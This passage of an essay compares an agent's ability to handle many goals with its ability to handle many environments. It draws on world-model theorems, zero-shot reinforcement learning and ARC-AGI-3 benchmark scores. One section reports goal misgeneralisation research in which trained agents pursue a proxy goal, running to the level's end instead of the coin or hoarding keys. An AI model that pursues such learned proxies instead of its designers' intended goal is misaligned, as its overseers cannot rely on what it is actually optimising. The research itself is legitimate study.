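The agent knows its goal in the first theorem and how the world has changed in the second, because there its policy takes the shift as an input. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and has to make good decisions at once, without experimenting on the patients. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same assumption by defining an agent as a map from interventions to policies.

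Richens and Everitt argue that telling the agent about the shift only makes its task easier. An agent that does well without this information would still satisfy the regret bound if it were given the information and ignored it, so the theorem would apply to that agent too.

This reasoning is correct, but few uninformed agents will satisfy the bound. Suppose the banker may fix the coin on either side, and the agent has one guess and no information about which side was chosen. Whichever side it guesses, its regret is 1 if the coin is fixed on the other. The best it can do is choose at random, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.5 no matter how much it knows about the original coin.

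When goals are folded into environments, the agent isn't told the goal or the shift unless the environment reveals them. The environments that Υ covers also aren't variations on one familiar world. At the start of an interaction, even AIXI can't identify which one it is in, so it would initially fail both guarantees in almost any of them.

The theorems therefore describe the knowledge an agent must already have to perform reliably from the outset, whereas Υ mostly measures the ability to acquire such knowledge. The theorems also apply to a learner once it has spent enough time in one world. If it can then carry out long goals on request, it must have learned that world's transition probabilities. But a high Υ doesn't show that the agent will carry out requests, and a learner that has mastered one rewarded task may never have needed most of those probabilities.

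An agent can also plan while it is still unsure what has changed. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, the agent assigns probabilities jointly to the current state and the shift that may have occurred, and updates them as it observes more. In the coin game, such an agent would start by guessing and improve over later rounds, so its early losses would measure its ignorance of both the shift and the coin.

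### Can an agent be reliable for every goal?

The first theorem assumes that an agent keeps the same failure rate for every goal up to some depth. *World Models in Pieces* proves that certain agents can't do this if the depth has no limit. For any failure rate below 1, such an agent does worse on some goal.

The proof takes one goal on which the agent falls short of the best possible performance and requires the agent to achieve it repeatedly, returning to the starting point each time. Suppose the agent's chance of achieving the goal once is 99 percent of the best possible chance. Its chance of succeeding every time falls to less than half of the best possible after 69 repetitions, and to less than a hundredth after 459. In general, if the shortfall on one goal is γ, the shortfall on the repeated goal exceeds a guaranteed maximum of δ after about log(1 − δ) / log(1 − γ) repetitions.

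*World Models in Pieces* presents this as a proof that universal agents are impossible, but it rules out only perfect agents, and only those that never randomise and have no memory, so that they choose each action from the current state and the goal alone. The lack of memory is a severe handicap. If the goal is "pull the left rope now, and pull the right rope later from the same position", such an agent always pulls the same rope from that position and so always fails, while an agent with memory can succeed every time. For agents without memory, a goal of depth two is therefore enough to break any guarantee, even without repetition.

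The argument from repetition has a gap when applied to the agents in the first theorem, which may use their whole history. It assumes that the agent tackles each repetition as it would tackle the goal on its own. But "do this 69 times" is a different instruction, and a goal-conditioned agent may respond to it differently. In principle, an agent could be one percent below the best on a single goal and perfect on all others, including the repeated version. Its failure rate would then stay at 0.01 at every depth.

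A real agent that fails to open a lock once in a hundred attempts will probably fail just as often when the lock is part of a longer task, and its errors will compound. The proof doesn't rule out universal agents in general, but it is a good reason not to use goal breadth as a pass-or-fail standard over goals of unlimited length. Almost every agent would fail, and the result would depend on the step it performs worst, even if that step rarely matters.

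A standard with a stated maximum depth avoids this problem, as does an average. Both Υ and Goertzel's measure are averages of a kind, so failing one goal lowers an agent's score only by that goal's weight. But long goals don't necessarily have small weights. "Do this 69 times" takes only a few more bits to describe than "do this", even though it can halve an agent's relative chance of success.

*World Models in Pieces* proposes checking agents one transition at a time. The tester uses goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single transition, such as the old rope ringing the bell. For the rope, the choice is between exactly r rings and exactly r + 1 rings in ten pulls. A perfect agent first prefers the smaller number at r = 7, which places the probability between 7/11 and 8/11. If the agent passes the check with a failure rate δ below 0.5 over n pulls, the error in the estimate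 is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

With ten pulls and a failure rate of 0.1, this bound is 0.08 for the rope, compared with 0.15 from the first theorem. With a thousand pulls, the new bound is the larger of the two, at 0.027 compared with 0.015, because its second term doesn't shrink as n grows. The new method is therefore better for short goals and very reliable agents. It also requires the tester to know the true probability, or a good estimate of it, beforehand, so it can be used to audit an agent's knowledge of a familiar world but is much less useful for discovering an unfamiliar one.

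The check is necessary because behaviour alone can mislead. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the rope works 40 percent of the time, and so switches at k = 4 in the two-button game. An observer who assumes that the agent is competent would conclude that the rope does work about 40 percent of the time, and the agent's choices would be perfect if it did. *World Models in Pieces* proves in general that an observer can explain poor performance this way, by constructing a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as good. Richens and colleagues use the same fact to recover an agent's beliefs, whether or not they are true, provided that the agent acts nearly optimally according to them.

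Checking single transitions suits an owner who wants to redirect a system to a particular goal, because only the steps toward that goal have to be reliable. An agent that misjudges the old rope can still be trusted to fetch a key from the next room, but it would be a poor choice for any task that depends on how often the bell will ring.

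## Do the two kinds of breadth come apart in trained agents?

The theorems on world models cover agents that meet strict guarantees, which trained agents don't have. But experimenters can train an agent on many worlds and see which goal it has learned, or train it on many goals and then change its world.

### Many layouts, one goal

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. When the researchers tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still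 dodged the enemies and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a different goal from the one its designers intended.

Folding makes this result less surprising. In the training levels, "collect the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" give the same reward, so the two goals fold into the same environments. Training on any number of these levels gives an agent no reason to prefer either goal. The agent can gain a lot of environment breadth, meaning that it copes with new layouts, while its designers are still wrong about which goal it has.

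The success rate alone understates the problem, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, and the trained agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues similarly counted how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they may not have ignored it completely.

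When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents found coins anywhere after training in which the coin's position varied only within the rightmost 20 percent of the level. The original failure therefore reflects a narrow training distribution more than a limit on what such agents can learn.

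Average scores would barely differ between an agent that seeks coins and one that seeks the end of the level. Suppose the second agent always runs to the end, collects every coin that lies there, and hits 55.5 percent of randomly placed coins by accident. If 2 percent of levels have random coins, it misses 44.5 percent of the coins in those levels, or about 0.9 percent of all coins. A perfect coin-seeker would therefore score less than one percentage point higher.

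Even the coin-seeker is hard to retarget. Its owner can steer it by moving the coin, but the agent has no input for telling it to avoid coins. CoinRun thus shows that an agent can have broad skill at one goal without being able to accept others. This is weak evidence about what broad training could achieve, because the training never required a second goal.

Langosco and colleagues found related failures in mazes. An agent trained to reach cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 percent of 102 trials. Its training rewards fit "find something yellow" as well as "find a line", so nothing in its training made colour the wrong choice.

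In a third game, the agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening them. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so picking up every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delayed their rewards. They behaved as if collecting keys, a useful subgoal in training, had become a goal in itself.

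It can also be unclear which part of an agent holds the goal. The CoinRun agents have one component that chooses actions and another that predicts rewards. Langosco and colleagues found that these components had learned different substitutes for the coin. Anyone editing the goal would first have to decide which component to change.

### Many goals in one world

The opposite experiment requires an agent that can take on many goals in a familiar world. Zero-shot reinforcement learning produces such agents by training them without rewards, on a record of which states followed which actions. Someone then supplies a reward function, which the agent should pursue without further training.

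One prominent method, forward–backward representations, comes from Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier (2021). It relies on the successor measure, M, which gives the time an agent can expect to spend in each state if it takes a certain action now and follows a certain policy afterwards. Later steps count for less. The value of the action is the reward in each state multiplied by the time spent there:

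Q(s, a) = Σ r(s⁺) M(s, a, s⁺),

with the sum running over all future states s⁺. M depends on the dynamics and the policy, while r is the goal, so the formula keeps apart what an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense combines.

Suppose a cleaning robot can turn left or right. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, starting from 1, so the weights of all the steps add up to 10. If the robot turns left, it expects to spend 6 of that 10 in the kitchen and 4 in the hall. If it turns right, it expects to spend 2 in the kitchen and 8 in the hall. If only the kitchen gives a reward of 1 per step, turning left is worth 6 and turning right is worth 2. If only the hall gives that reward, turning left is worth 4 and turning right is worth 8. The robot can compare its options under either goal without learning anything new about the house.

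The difficulty is that a new goal usually calls for a new policy, which changes M. Touati and Ollivier therefore train a whole family of policies, each with its own label, a list of numbers called z. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, explain how the parts fit together:

- A forward network, F, takes the current state, a possible action and z, and summarises where policy z will lead.
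- A backward network, B, summarises each state as a possible destination.
- The product of the two summaries approximates the successor measure.
- To assign a goal, the owner averages r(s)B(s) over the recorded states, which gives z.
- In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

This is close to pure retargetability, because giving the agent a new goal requires only computing one average over stored data, without changing the networks. However, the reward can depend only on the state, or on the state and the action, so the method shares the limits of Markov rewards. The summaries in B must also be able to represent the reward.

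The policies are also often suboptimal, even when the dynamics stay the same. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) improved the performance of four zero-shot methods by 10 to 40 percent by searching for a better z over a few tens of practice episodes. These agents are therefore easy to redirect to a new goal, but they still need some practice to perform their best on it.

### What happens when the dynamics change?

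Bobrin and colleagues trained forward–backward agents on records from many worlds with hidden differences, such as the positions of walls and doors. Suppose going left leads to the goal in one layout and going right leads there in another. The correct choice gives 8 units of time at the goal and the wrong choice gives 0. If half the record comes from each layout, both choices look equally good, with an average of 4. When Bobrin and colleagues trained the method on two layouts separately, it learned a suitable route for each, but training on mixed layouts produced a compromise that could be poor in all of them.

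They address this by giving the agent a second input. Before the test, the agent receives a short record of random movements in the new world, without rewards. Another network turns this record into a list of numbers, h, that describes the world's dynamics. The agent then uses h for the world and z for the goal. An extended version, Rotation-FB, also trains each world's policies in a separate region of the space of labels.

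The table compares scores in training worlds with scores in new worlds. In PointMass, the agent moves through a randomly generated maze to a target. In AntWind, a simulated robot must walk forward in winds from different directions. Scene varies the friction, from 0.4 to 1.0 in training and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the new worlds.

| Method | PointMass, training / new | AntWind, training / new | Scene, training / new |
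|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forward–backward | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| With the number of the training world | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
| With an inferred h | 0.76 / 0.45 | 680 / 550 | 0.60 / 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

The first row is poor evidence that goal breadth collapses when the world changes, because the plain method already did badly in its training worlds, and in PointMass it did no better than random movement. The second row is closer to the right test. Those agents performed very well when they received the number of a familiar world, but lost nearly all of that performance in an unfamiliar one. Part of the loss occurred because the numbers only identify training worlds, so the agents had no way to interpret them in a new world.

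The last two rows show that the agent can avoid much of the loss if it can find out about the new dynamics before it starts. This took enough data to cover a full 100-step episode, as well as training on varied layouts. Scores rose quickly up to about 25 layouts and hardly at all after that. Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of changes and that random movements might reveal too little in a more complicated world.

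These tests also covered a narrow range of goals. AntWind has a single goal, to walk forward as fast as possible, and the maze tasks differ only in where the agent has to go. The experiment therefore gives much better evidence about environment breadth in agents built for many goals than about how many goals those agents can still achieve when the environment changes.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) applied this kind of method to a humanoid robot. The researchers attached an extra 4 kg to the robot's torso and had it try to stand on one leg. With the original z, the robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. They then searched for a better z without changing the network's weights, using a reward for keeping the right foot raised without unwanted contact. With the new z, the robot stood for over 15 seconds. In a leaping task with altered friction, a similar search reduced the tracking error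 by about 29 percent.

Here the researchers used the goal input, z, to compensate for a change in the dynamics. The owner wanted the same pose before and after the change, but needed a different z to get it. So z labels a way of moving more than it describes what the owner wants, and a label that works well for one body can work badly for a heavier one. This is encouraging for retargetability, because an owner can correct the robot's behaviour without retraining it. But she may have to search for the right label again whenever the world changes, even if her goal stays the same.

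### Training on both: XLand

DeepMind's XLand, a large collection of simulated three-dimensional playgrounds and games, varies worlds and goals together. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the games have goals made from simple relations, such as being near one object, holding another or seeing an opponent. An agent might have to put a purple sphere near a yellow pyramid in one world and stay out of sight in the next.

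The agents always received a description of their goal along with what they saw. After training on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, they earned some reward in every test level that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that they had not trained on. This is evidence that the agents can be retargeted by description, although the descriptions used a fixed vocabulary that the agents had practised extensively. That vocabulary could not express a goal such as "make as little noise as possible".

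*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added rules about what happens when objects touch, such as turning into a third object or disappearing. The agents still received their goal, but they couldn't always see these rules. In one test, the goal is to hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One pair of objects produces the cube, and another pair vanishes on contact. The agent gets several attempts, and the objects are reset each time, so it has to remember which pair worked. On new tasks, the agents improved over successive attempts without any change to their weights.

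The later agents therefore had to discover the dynamics but not the goal. Their improvement shows the kind of environment breadth that Υ rewards, which is learning how a new world works, without the losses from having to work out the goal. But each game has its own world and its own goal, so an average over all the games still mixes the two kinds of breadth.

### Withholding the goal: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives the player neither the goal nor the rules. The accompanying paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists goal-setting, or identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions, among the abilities the benchmark tests. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, the number of levels completed, and whether the game is still running, won or lost. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*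 (2026) explains, the player has to work out what the actions do, which part of the grid it controls and what counts as winning. Early levels introduce single mechanics, and later ones combine them.

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with a human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline is the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. Each completed level earns (h/a)², where h is the human's number of actions and a is the agent's. Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. According to *Schema* (2026), a level can earn at most 1.15, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

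For example, suppose a game has three levels and the human needs ten actions for each. An agent that takes ten actions on the first level and twenty on the second, and never finishes the third, scores (1 × 1 + 2 × ¼) / 6, or 25 percent. Exploration therefore lowers the score sharply, whether the agent is looking for the goal or learning how the game works.

The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1 percent at the launch. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100.00 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The table doesn't list the harness (the software that connects a model to the games) used for these scores.

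This omission matters because the harness can change a score a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two September results for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, which the organisers keep for their own evaluations. The model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which carries forward notes the model selects, and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The November table lists GPT-6 at 99.95 percent, close to the second figure, so the other recent scores near 100 percent may also come from such adapters.

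Neither harness reveals the goal, so better goal descriptions can't explain the 37-point gap. Memory is a more likely explanation. An agent that forgets what it has tried may have to rediscover the win condition, the rules or its plan, and the score doesn't show which of these it lost. Reasoning effort seems to matter less than memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

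Earlier models benefited from better memory too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once its harness retained its reasoning and condensed the conversation. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), changing only a general instruction about when to return control raised both tested models' average scores on the 25 public games. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot infer goals.

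High scores may also come partly from familiarity with this kind of puzzle. The Decoder describes an early test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a known game with a hand-designed harness, but 0 percent on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the harness had done much of the adapting, as Deep Blue's programmers had for chess.

A later model, Claude Opus 5, reached 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, up from the previous record of 7.8 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this jump with results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training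 on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used in training. The ARC Prize team instead credits stronger reasoning. Both explanations could be partly right, and we can't infer from either how easily the model would accept a new goal in a game it already knew.

The recent near-perfect scores are still substantial evidence of breadth. The semi-private games are not public, and ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It also turned the games' mechanics into compact logical rules and used them to plan. But ARC-AGI-3 changes the rules and the win condition together from one game to the next. Success shows that a system can discover both, but the score combines the two discoveries into one number, as Υ does.

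*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) looks more closely at how players make these discoveries, comparing what people say as they think aloud during play with the behaviour of language-model agents. Both people and agents act sometimes to reach a goal, sometimes to gather information and sometimes to do both. Both commonly test hypotheses, but people explore without a definite hypothesis more often than agents do. Because a single action can serve both purposes, counting actions doesn't show how much effort a player put into finding the goal.

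Telling the player the win condition would help to reveal this, but the player did not have that information in any of the runs scored above. Suppose a human needs 40 actions for a level, and an agent uses 60 to find out what counts as winning and 20 to win. The agent scores (40/80)², or 25 percent. If it could skip the first 60 actions, it would get full marks. An agent that uses 20 actions to find the goal and 20 to achieve it gets full marks either way, so near-perfect scores can hide the extra actions an agent needs when it isn't told the goal. The comparison should therefore report the number of actions as well as the capped score.

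A tester could measure how easily a language model can be redirected by letting it master a game with the instruction "fill every socket" and then changing the goal to "empty every socket" while keeping the mechanics the same. As in the game with sixteen doors, the tester would do this both with and without telling the model about the change.
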